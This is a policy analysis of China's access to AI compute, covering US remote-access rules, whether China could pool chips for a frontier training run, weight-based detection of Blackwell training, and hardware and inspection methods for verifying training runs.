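The American rule on rented computing power puts about 1.2 million H100e at risk. That is a fifth to a quarter of what Chinese developers can reach, and about a third of what they can use for frontier training. Most of it is in a few places. Three sites in Johor hold roughly 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at places linked to Chinese tenants.

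The rule will probably remove less than the full amount. ChinaTalk considers its reach the largest unknown and points to three ways it could fall short:

- Officials could approve many of the licences.
- The exemption for recommendation systems could cover a lot of compute. One company that runs two of the largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance, and officials would have to decide which of that customer's work qualifies.
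- Chinese companies could keep renting through intermediaries, or move to data centres in the United States, which the rule doesn't currently cover.

In ChinaTalk's model, every 10% of rented compute that the rule stops delays China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in its headline would therefore require the rule to stop a little over half of the rentals. Distillation may make the delay in China's AI models shorter than the delay in compute.

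The rule could affect growth more than it affects today's total. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected rented compute to rise from 1 million H100e to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That increase was more than two-fifths of the growth it expected from all sources. If rentals stayed at 1 million, China would have about 7 million H100e at the end of 2027 instead of 8.8 million. If rentals ended completely and nothing replaced them, it would have 6 million, still more than it has now.

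The US government had already blocked some of this growth. ByteDance and Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, nearly as much computing power as China's entire rented supply, but the Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. In early November, Oracle also cancelled a reported plan to lease 100,000 chips to Tencent. Nvidia told data-centre operators that month that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, so an operator could still rent nearly half its chips to Chinese customers.

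The loss would hurt some developers more than others. Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips and will be first in line for the best Chinese ones. Alibaba also plans to train more of its Qwen models on T-Head's chips. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai have no comparable businesses to pay for replacements. A large national total would help these four developers little unless the companies or the government that control the chips agree to share them.

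## Whether China could gather enough chips for one frontier training run

Chinese developers have access to about 4.4 million H100-equivalents (H100e), but many companies own or use those chips, and a frontier model usually comes from one developer's training run. Barath Harithas, then a senior fellow at the think tank CSIS, argued in its *Securing the AGI Laurel* that China could compete from far behind if it gave enough chips to a single laboratory.

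### The concentration argument

Harithas agreed with supporters of export controls that the best models depend on compute. He projected that by the end of 2025 the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips and China 4.6 million. But he thought this threefold gap mattered less than whether China could concentrate enough chips for one laboratory to match the largest American training runs. He compared this to nuclear deterrence, which doesn't require a country to have as many weapons as its rival.

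The largest American runs at the time used about 100,000 chips, at xAI's data centre in Memphis. Harithas judged that China could already match that, and might keep pace as American clusters grew to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips. He still thinks export controls can work, because he expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, when a mix of smuggled, downgraded and domestic chips would no longer be enough. The controls would make it too expensive for China to compete, even without stopping every chip.

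His main claim seems right. A developer with 200,000 chips can train the same model whether its country has one million or ten million. The comparison with deterrence is weaker, because frontier runs keep growing and a cluster that is large enough this year may be too small next year. A country's total compute also limits how many copies of its models it can run.

### Counting chips of unequal power

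Harithas's Chinese total consists of 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20-class chips and 1.9 million Huawei Ascends. Harithas counts each as one chip, although their speeds differ widely. A cluster of 100,000 H20s has the arithmetic power of only 15,000 H100s, while 100,000 Ascend 910Cs match about 79,000. The B30A, a Blackwell chip once proposed for the Chinese market, would also count as one chip, even though the Institute for Progress estimates that it would be more than 12 times as powerful as the H20.

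He also expected about twice as many Ascends as Huawei seems to have made in 2024 and 2025. But he left out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, which together probably came to more than a million H100e, so the errors partly cancel out. He projected 4.6 million chips for China, while later estimates range from 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e for the start of 2026.

His comparison of computing speeds exaggerates the gap. He credits the leading American laboratories with 8,840 exaflops, about 30 times China's national target of 300 for 2025. But he assumes 4,000 trillion operations a second for each H100, about four times its dense 16-bit speed. At 16 bits, the same chips would provide about 2,200 exaflops. China had reported 788 exaflops at that precision by June 2025, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). That makes the gap less than threefold, though the comparison is between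 a few American companies and all of China.

### How many chips a run needs

At the 35% utilisation assumed earlier, one H100 performs about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, and at 20% about 1.7 × 10^21. Dividing the size of a run by these figures gives the number of H100e it needs:

| Size of run | H100e at 35% utilisation | H100e at 20% utilisation | Share of the 4.4 million H100e China can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
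| 10^26 FLOP | 33,000 | 59,000 | about 1% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 170,000 | 290,000 | 4–7% |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.7 million | 2.9 million | 38–67% |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size Harithas had in mind, would take 167 days to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP at the higher utilisation. Colossus 2, now the largest AI data centre, has roughly 1.2 million H100e and could perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP in about five months. An American company could therefore complete the larger run if it used a whole site of that size for training.

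By these totals, China could manage the smaller run without disrupting most of its other users. About 3.2 million of the 4.4 million H100e are in China, where foreign governments can't cut off access to them. The larger run, at 5 × 10^27 FLOP, would be a national undertaking because it would take between half and nine-tenths of those chips for more than three months.

The table assumes 16-bit speeds. A run that used 8-bit numbers throughout could need only half as many chips, if utilisation stayed the same.

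### DeepSeek's planned data centre

The largest reported cluster of Chinese chips would be too small to complete the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (September 2026) cited people familiar with the plan as saying that DeepSeek would install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre it is building. That is about 80,000 H100e. At 35% utilisation, the cluster could perform 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days and would take about seven months to reach 5 × 10^26. At 20%, it could perform 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days and would take about a year.

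DeepSeek currently plans to use these chips to run its models, not to train them, according to Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*. Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* finds this notable because Huawei also designed the chip for training, and adds that neither company has confirmed the plan.

The chips may also arrive slowly. The order equals half of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, and Outlook Business says filling it could take more than a year. DeepSeek plans about a gigawatt of capacity in the region, so the Huawei chips would account for only part of it. If DeepSeek changed its mind about training, it could have one of the largest domestic clusters available, but probably not before late 2027.

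### What the arithmetic leaves out

China's stock of AI chips includes several generations of Nvidia and Ascend chips. During most large training runs, the chips regularly pause to combine their results, so the slowest group holds up the rest. A developer can give slower chips less work, but usually finds it easier to use one model of chip.

Even so, one type of Chinese chip could supply more than enough compute for the smaller run, though far too little for the larger one. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will have made about a million Ascend 910Cs in 2025 and 2026, equal to roughly 820,000 H100e. If someone gathered all of them in working order, they could perform 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilisation, or 1.4 × 10^27 at 20%.

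Networks are harder to pool. The smaller run's 170,000 H100e would take about 330,000 Ascend 950s, or 40 of Huawei's SuperPoDs at their full advertised size of 8,192 chips. According to Inc. Russia, Huawei says it will soon be able to join up to 100,000 Ascends in a cluster. The run would need more than three such clusters working together. Harithas notes reports that Chinese developers already train across separate data centres. Doing so with few delays requires training methods in which distant groups of chips exchange results less often.

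More chips also mean more failures. If each chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 330,000 would lose one about every eight minutes, twice as often as a cluster of H100s with the same total speed. Developers save copies of the model during training and keep spare chips ready, but each interruption still delays the run.

Software affects utilisation even when nothing breaks. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei raised utilisation from 18.9% on 4,000 Ascends to 30.0% on 6,000. Its engineers simulated possible model designs to find one that suited the chips, then improved how the system divided and scheduled the work. These results make 20% and 35% reasonable cases, but the run discussed here would need about 50 times as many chips as Huawei used.

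The main run is also only part of developing a model. Developers first test designs and data in many smaller experiments. After the main run, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is trained to favor whatever succeeded. Much of the compute for this stage goes to generating the attempts, which is closer to inference. Chips doing this work need to communicate less with one another, so a developer could spread this stage across different locations or types of chip more easily than the main run.

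Finally, the training run would take chips away from other users. ChinaTalk estimated early this year that China's AI services needed about 431,000 H100e. If they still needed only that many, China could spare 170,000 H100e without closing many services. But demand has probably grown, and Inc. Russia reports that Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60% because components are scarce. At those prices, few owners are likely to leave large clusters idle.

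### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese developers have completed training runs on domestic chips, mostly much smaller than a frontier run. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Huawei's public runs up to July 2025 used only several thousand chips each. The main cases differ in how well outsiders can check them:

| Developer and model | Chips | Result | Source of the claim |
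|---|---|---|---|
| iFlytek, Spark 3.5 (January 2024) | Chinese, number not given | Completed, reportedly the first large language model trained only on Chinese hardware | Reports cited by Blablová and Rahman |
| Huawei, Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | 6,000 Ascends | Completed | Technical paper |
| DeepSeek, R2 | Ascends, number not given | Failed, and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia | Account given by Epoch AI |
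| Meituan, a model announced in June 2026 | 50,000 Chinese chips | Completed | Company statement |

Huawei says that Pangu Ultra MoE performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025. Even if all 6,000 chips were 910Cs, running them for 100 days at 30% utilisation would provide 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the smaller frontier run. The paper *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes a second Huawei model, whose developers adapted the design to the chips by dividing its sub-networks into groups so that each chip got a more equal share of the work. They also reported a 35% relative gain in utilisation from improvements to the training system.

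DeepSeek's failure shows how much depends on this kind of work. Epoch AI says Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek with R2, but the two companies still couldn't complete a training run. DeepSeek is one of China's most capable developers, so a lack of skill probably doesn't explain the failure. Blablová and Rahman report that DeepSeek's tests also found a 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance, less than the 76% suggested by the peak speeds they list.

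Meituan, a delivery company, provides the best evidence of progress since then. If its 50,000 chips were Ascend 910Bs or 910Cs, they had the arithmetic power of about 19,000 to 40,000 H100s. The upper figure would allow 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilisation, though Meituan may have trained for less time. Soha's Vietnamese report *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* says Meituan trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on clusters of its own specialised chips. If LongCat-2.0 is the model trained on the 50,000 chips, the run may not have used Ascends.

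Few other developers have adopted Ascend chips. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, checked the 4,000 most downloaded ones in May 2026 and found only one notable laboratory using Ascend, Zhipu. Developers often don't disclose their hardware, so the audit could have missed others. Inc. Russia says the leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, still use mainly Nvidia chips for training and Chinese ones for inference.

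### Traces of Blackwell in published models

Some of the strongest evidence about which chips developers train on comes from the models themselves. Will DePue's analysis, which ChinaTalk cited and his group Unemployment Labs published on 12 November, found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six Chinese models released since April, including DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

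DePue looked at how developers set a model's weights before training begins. As Kasanmascheff, in *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, explains, the method has four steps:

1. Software fills the weights with random-looking numbers. The numbers come from a generator that always gives the same sequence if it starts from the same value, called a seed.
2. PyTorch divides this job among parallel workers. The number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132, B200s and B300s have 148, and GB200s and GB300s have 152.
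3. The number of workers determines where each number lands. With 48 workers, one of them might fill positions 1, 49 and 97. With 40, it would fill positions 1, 41 and 81.
4. Training changes most of the weights but leaves some untouched, such as those for symbols that never appear in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced these surviving numbers.

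He then repeated the process on real chips. A B300 exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of V4-Flash's weights. An H100 reproduced none of those rows but all 57,344 surviving values in the older DeepSeek-V3, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian report. The method also gave the right answer for 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

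AMD's MI300X could leave the same pattern if an operator switched off about half of its processing units. For V4-Flash, DePue ruled this out using small differences in how Nvidia and AMD chips do arithmetic. Of the 377 surviving values affected by those differences, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He considers AMD very unlikely for the other five models, since an operator would have little reason to set up a cluster that way.

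A match identifies the chip that set the starting numbers. It doesn't prove that the model was trained on the same kind of chip, because a developer could start a model on one machine and train it on another. It also doesn't show where the chip was, who owned it or whether anyone broke the law. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* points out that renting Blackwells abroad did not appear to be illegal for Chinese companies. The six models aren't all independent cases either, since Moonshot built Kimi K3.1-Pro from K3.

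By mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Soha reports that DePue said unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed the results.

Other reports make training on Blackwells more plausible. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) describes claims that smugglers installed chips in foreign data centres, waited for inspectors to approve them, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* reports that an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia, and would try to remove the technical traces before releasing it. DePue found no trace in DeepSeek's later V4.1-Flash, but that could simply be because training had changed the relevant weights.

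### How large the known runs were

DePue's estimates of how many chips were used are much less certain than his identification of the chips. He calculated them from each model's size, the likely amount of training data and an assumed utilisation of 35%. His central figures are 4,500 Blackwells for Kimi K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and about 12,000 for the five largest runs together. For V4-Flash he gives 1,000 to 1,500, with a wider range of 250 to 4,500. The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* reports that the researchers said they were not confident in these numbers.

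If K3 was trained on 4,500 Blackwells for two to three months, its training used about 2 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP at 16-bit speeds, a twentieth of the smaller frontier run. All 12,000 chips would be equivalent to about 30,000 H100s, less than 1% of the computing power Chinese developers can access.

These figures cover only the final runs. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* quotes the researchers' view that the laboratories' total spending on restricted chips is probably in the billions of dollars, several times the roughly $500 million they estimated for the five runs. Experiments and failed attempts may therefore use more compute than the runs that produce the published models.

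Moonshot apparently struggled to gather enough chips even for a run of K3's size. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that it used Blackwells belonging to two Chinese firms because neither had enough alone, and had to link eight-chip servers across data centres. This doesn't fit perfectly with DePue's result, because K3's trace matches GB200s or GB300s, which Nvidia usually sells in larger racks, while eight-chip servers usually contain B200s or B300s. Moonshot may have used both kinds. If the report is broadly right, one of China's leading developers had to assemble a few thousand chips through private deals, even though the country has millions.

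### Plans to pool compute

China's main official project for sharing compute is the National Unified Computing Power Network, which it launched in 2022. CSIS compares the network to an electricity grid because it is meant to let users in one region draw on data centres in another. The plan for 2025 was 300 exaflops of computing power, 60% of it at designated national hubs.

Chips are much less interchangeable than electricity. A network that sends each customer's job to whichever data centre has room can serve thousands of small jobs well, but a frontier run needs a large share of the chips, connected by fast links, to work on the same job for months. The network could help officials find free capacity, but its existence is not evidence that they have reserved any for a single run.

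The computing centres are also spread out. Tao reports that technology companies and state-owned enterprises are leading their construction in more than 30 cities. China's 788 exaflops in June 2025 would have equalled about 800,000 H100e if the official figures are comparable. If 30 cities had equal shares, each would have had about 27,000 H100e, and a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have needed the chips of six or seven cities for 100 days.

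A recent policy may make pooling easier. Tao says that government-supported data centres must now use only Chinese chips, and that projects already under way must replace foreign chips. This should make the state-supported stock more uniform, though it will still include chips from several Chinese designers.

The Communist Party has also created bodies that could direct such an effort. In 2023 it set up the Central Science and Technology Commission and made the slimmed-down science ministry its executive office. State media revealed in June 2024 that Ding Xuexiang, China's first-ranked vice premier, leads the commission. He also leads a group that approves semiconductor mergers and directs research money to technologies in which China depends on others. Harithas infers from this that Beijing is preparing to concentrate its resources. Ding's authority would make that easier, but CSIS gives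 no example of either body taking chips from several companies to train one model.

### Companies still compete for chips

Beijing has used its power over imports to spread chips among companies. Several large internet companies reportedly obtained about 10,000 Nvidia H200s each this year. At 35% utilisation, each batch could perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as DePue's estimate for K3. If Beijing had wanted one much larger run, it could have sent all the chips to one developer.

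Huawei also seems to be dividing its chips among many buyers. Outlook Business reports that Huawei is weighing DeepSeek's order against those of other customers while trying to keep small quantities for export. The 60% price increase suggests that buyers' willingness to pay still strongly affects who gets the 950DT.

Chinese companies are spending more to compete with one another. Tencent's capital spending nearly tripled as it built infrastructure for more powerful models, The Information reported in August. A researcher at a large Chinese technology company said K3 had started a new "arms race" within the country's AI industry, according to Tom's Hardware.

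This competition makes it harder for anyone to carry out one enormous training run. Blablová and Rahman calculated in July 2025 that China's Ascends could in theory perform 10^28 FLOP a year, but thought the chips were probably not enough to create leading models, because dozens of developers shared them, inference took up much of their time, and large Huawei clusters had performed poorly. Their theoretical total implies almost 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilisation. Even then, China had enough Ascends on paper for the smaller run, and the main obstacles were that the chips were split among developers and hard to make work together.

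But competition also produces better models. Several laboratories can test different designs, and a failed run at one doesn't stop the others. If Beijing put most of its chips into a single project, it would be depending on one group of researchers and one approach. Officials may therefore prefer to keep the chips divided among developers as long as several of them stay close to the frontier.

### Why Chinese models trail by only months

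Chinese models trail American ones by less than the difference in compute might suggest. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese developer was about six months behind. Tao cites estimates that the United States has about five times as much AI compute as China, and perhaps ten times as much in high-performance clusters. DePue's figures imply that K3 used about a twentieth of the compute of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run.

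Part of the answer is that even a large multiple can correspond to a fairly short time. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer with less compute can match an older model simply by waiting. It gets there sooner if its own compute is also growing. The table assumes growth of 2.6 times a year, the recent rate for the world's AI chips:

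| Difference in compute | Expected delay from better methods alone | Expected delay if compute also grows 2.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 19 months | 10 months |
| 10 times | 27 months | 14 months |
| 20 times | 35 months | 18 months |

This simple model explains why a tenfold difference doesn't put China ten years behind, but it still predicts a delay of more than six months. Several other factors could explain the discrepancy.

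Chinese developers may get more from each operation. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the threat of losing access to American chips pushed Chinese laboratories to innovate. DeepSeek's efficient designs support this, but Chinese developers publish many of their methods, so American developers can soon use them too. Better methods can explain a lasting difference only if Chinese developers keep finding new methods first or keep some secret.

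Distillation could save Chinese developers much of the work. Anthropic's complaint about 16 million fraudulent exchanges suggests that some of them used this method on a large scale, though the complaint doesn't show how much their models gained.

Hidden access to Nvidia chips is another possible explanation, and DePue's study makes it more credible. But hidden access can't explain much by itself, because estimates of total Chinese compute already include smuggled and rented chips, and DePue's figures suggest the runs were small.

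The six-month estimate could also be too low. American companies sometimes keep their best models private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so comparing public models can understate the gap. Chinese models may also do better on published tests than on unfamiliar work.

If Chinese developers are unusually efficient, a centralised run with 20 times K3's compute could take them past the best American models. If they have relied heavily on distillation, the extra compute would help less near the frontier, because they would have no stronger model to copy.

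## How a centralised Chinese training run could be detected, declared and checked

How much other governments could learn about a very large, centralised Chinese training run would depend on whose chips Beijing used and whether it declared the run. If it rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Washington could penalise the suppliers and data-centre operators involved. Washington would have no such leverage over a run on Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, which foreigners could inspect only with China's permission. If China kept the run secret, outsiders would have only satellite images, intelligence and estimates of how many chips Chinese factories had made.

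The table shows which instruments would help in each case and whose consent they need.

| Instrument | American chips abroad | Declared run on Chinese chips in China | Undeclared run on Chinese chips in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | Yes, and Washington decides | No | No |
| Cloud customer checks | Yes, if the operator cooperates | Only if China requires them and shares the results | No |
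| Chip registry | Yes, from sellers' records | Yes, if China opens its records | Only by revealing missing chips, if China had already agreed to a registry |
| On-chip mechanisms | Location only, through Nvidia's software | Only if China adopts them | Only if China had already put them on every chip |
| Satellite and power evidence | Yes, without consent | Yes, without consent | Yes, without consent |
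| Inspection | Yes, with the operator's and host country's consent | Yes, with China's consent | Only if China lets inspectors visit suspected sites |
| Checks on workloads | Yes, with the operator's consent | Yes, with China's and the developer's consent | No |
| Monitoring of chip and memory factories | Yes, with the consent of Taiwan, South Korea and the companies | Yes, with China's consent | Yes, if China had agreed to it before making the chips |

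### American chips abroad

Washington's main tool here is the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, which requires suppliers to check who owns a foreign data centre's customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects suppliers to keep records of these checks and to warn the data centre that later rentals to Chinese companies may need a licence. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by notifying a company that particular chips present an unacceptable risk. If American intelligence learned that a Chinese state project was renting a cluster, BIS could act against that data centre without changing the rule.

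Jones Day notes that the rule counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a supplier can't avoid responsibility by ignoring obvious signs. But WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't define "remote access", which leaves room for disputes about unusual arrangements.

None of this requires China's consent, but the host country's help matters. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Officials could compare the two figures. A site that imported 20,000 H100s should draw about 25 megawatts before cooling when busy, so if it never drew more than 10 megawatts, its operator would have to explain where the other chips were.

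Paper records don't stop anyone from moving the hardware. Bloomberg found Nvidia Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data centre, and their manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. A check on the chips themselves might have shown that they had left Malaysia.

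### Nvidia's location technology

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. Earlier that month it had required the software only of Southeast Asian cloud companies that wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Nvidia said the wider requirement will "help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

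CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), a Vietnamese report, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an Italian one, describe how it works:

1. Nvidia builds a digital certificate into each data-centre chip during manufacture.
2. The data centre installs an open-source program that reads the chip's power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, but can't change how the chip runs.
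3. The system signs these readings with the chip's certificate and sends them to Nvidia's servers.
4. Nvidia uses the delay to estimate where the chip is.

The last step relies on the limited speed of signals in optical fibre, which travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply comes back after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

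The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but not Johor from Singapore, which is across a narrow strait, or one data centre from its neighbour.

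The signature is the weaker part of the system. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that anyone who extracted a chip's private key, the secret number used to create its signature, could falsify the chip's location. They think chips need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on this method against another state.

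The software covers more than 100,000 chips so far, less than 2% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship this year. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it hasn't said what will happen to companies that don't comply. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, so a Chinese developer could train a model in Johor on chips that are where they should be.

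The Chip Security Act, which congressional leaders have agreed to add to the annual defence bill, would make this kind of tracking a legal requirement. The March 2026 version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that the tracking was feasible. The industry's trade association, which includes Nvidia, had called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

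The Act may not lead to remote tracking, because Commerce could choose on-site audits instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March text calls only for "periodic" audits, and that a company can move incriminating items off-site if it knows the date beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and Commerce could address it by making the visits random.

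### Why these tools don't bind Huawei's chips

Fleet Intelligence works because Nvidia made the chip, issued its certificate and runs the servers that check it. Huawei's Ascend chips have no Nvidia certificate, and Chinese data centres that use them don't need Nvidia's approval or an American export licence. Huawei could build a similar system, but other governments would then have to trust certificates issued by a company under Beijing's authority. Beijing would be equally wary of a foreign design, because it has already questioned whether Nvidia's location software was a backdoor.

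A more ambitious idea, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), has the same problem. Engineers would attach a secure second processor to each AI chip. This processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the work the operator had declared, or restrict which other chips the AI chip could exchange data with. A protective enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Nvidia's current software reports on a chip but doesn't control what the chip computes.

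China could probably make such a device. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of Scher and Thiergart's work, notes that the monitoring processor has a lighter workload than the AI chip and may be easier to make. An older Chinese manufacturing process might therefore be good enough. But both governments would have to examine the design, watch the devices being made and fitted, and agree on who would hold the keys.

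### Counting Chinese chips from the factory onward

For a declared run on Chinese chips, inspectors would start with the number of chips China has. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because these may be hard to find and developers are learning to train across several sites. Chips also pass through only a few factories before they spread out.

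In China's case, monitors would follow logic dies from SMIC and memory from CXMT and XMC to the packaging plants, then record each finished chip before it left for a data centre. If a packager receives enough parts for 1,000 chips, monitors should be able to account for 1,000 chips, working or scrapped.

Monitors would need to watch packagers destroy failed chips instead of relying on reported yields, because packagers could hide working chips by declaring them as scrap. Epoch AI assumed that 80% of Huawei's packages work, so making 1.5 million Ascends this year takes parts for about 1.9 million. If the true yield were 85% and the packagers still declared 80%, about 94,000 working chips would be missing from the records. At this year's average speed, those chips would equal 55,000 H100s, enough for a training run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilisation, which is 16 times the European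 threshold.

Factory monitoring also can't account for chips made before it began. China already has about two million H100-equivalents (H100e) of Chinese-made chips, plus imported and smuggled ones. Its government may not know where all the smuggled chips are, since their owners had good reason to hide them. Even a fairly honest first declaration would probably contain large errors. Scher and colleagues propose looking for existing chips through mandatory reports, supply-chain records, power use, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence.

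Once inspectors knew where the declared chips were, they could visit the sites, count the chips, check them for tampering and install cameras to make sure none were removed. This would require China's permission but no new technology. Scher and colleagues would begin with on-site inspections and replace some of them with on-chip mechanisms once those became secure enough.

### Showing that a cluster isn't doing a large run

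A data centre would look the same to an inspector whether its chips were answering users' questions or training a new model. Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to tell the difference.

With compute accounting, the data centre keeps a log of what its chips did and for how long. The operator then has to show that the hours it can't account for are too few for a forbidden run. How strict this must be depends on the limit. DeepSeek's planned cluster of 160,000 Ascend 950DTs could perform about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 35% utilisation:

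| Limit on a training run | Time the whole cluster would need | Share of 100 days' work that would have to go unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 10 hours | 0.4% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4 days | 4% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 42 days | 42% |

Inspectors enforcing a limit of 10^24 would have to account for nearly every hour, while those enforcing a limit of 10^26 could tolerate large gaps. The gaps would have to be smaller if the operator reached higher utilisation than it declared.

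Inspectors would check the log by re-running some of the declared work and comparing the results. They wouldn't have to repeat much of it. Suppose an operator had to falsify 300 entries to hide a run, and inspectors re-ran a random 1% of all entries. If a re-run always exposed a false entry, the chance of missing all 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

Finding a place to do the re-run is difficult because it needs the developer's code and data, which neither the company nor its government will want to hand over. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both countries trust not to leak secrets, and call this "a tall order". Since different makes of chip can give slightly different results, a centre that checked work done on Ascends would probably need its own Ascends, and American experts would have to establish that they could trust those chips.

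Inspectors could also try to recognise training from outside, for example by its pattern of power use. That would protect the developer's secrets, but a state could disguise the pattern to deceive them. Brief access to the code would help, because inspectors could record the patterns that known workloads produce. Scher and Thiergart still expect this method to be difficult to rely on.

They are more hopeful about limiting how much data can enter and leave a group of chips. When a model is in use, the chips receive and send text, which is very little data. During training, groups of chips must exchange corrections to the model's weights. For a model with a trillion weights, one full set of 16-bit corrections is 2 trillion bytes. If 128 chips each produced 1,000 pieces of text a second at about 4 bytes each, they would need to send only about half a million bytes a second. Even if the limit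 were ten times that rate, sending one set of corrections would take more than four and a half days, and a training run needs a great many such exchanges.

Operators could impose this limit with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't have to see any code. But it wouldn't prevent every kind of training. Developers are finding ways to exchange less data during training, and reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts, which creates less network traffic.

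The limit would also disadvantage Huawei more than Nvidia. A group of 128 chips, the size in Scher and Thiergart's example, is only two racks of Huawei's Atlas 950, which can in principle join 8,192 chips. Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking many of them, so small isolated groups would take away one of its main advantages even when it was only running models. Nvidia's 72-chip racks already keep most traffic inside the rack. China could reasonably ask for larger groups, which would make the limit less effective.

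MIRI suggests eventually building chips that can run models but not train them. Huawei's 950PR wouldn't qualify. Its slow memory makes it poorly suited to training, but nothing in its design is known to prevent training, and a determined state could accept the inefficiency.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to start very soon, although they say most of the methods they describe need years of research. An early start could work because inspectors with enough access can do without much of the new technology.

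### Undeclared runs on Chinese chips

Outsiders have the fewest options when a training run is secret. Harack and colleagues say that satellites and intelligence can reveal the broad outline of another country's computing and power infrastructure but are of limited use for learning what its computers are doing.

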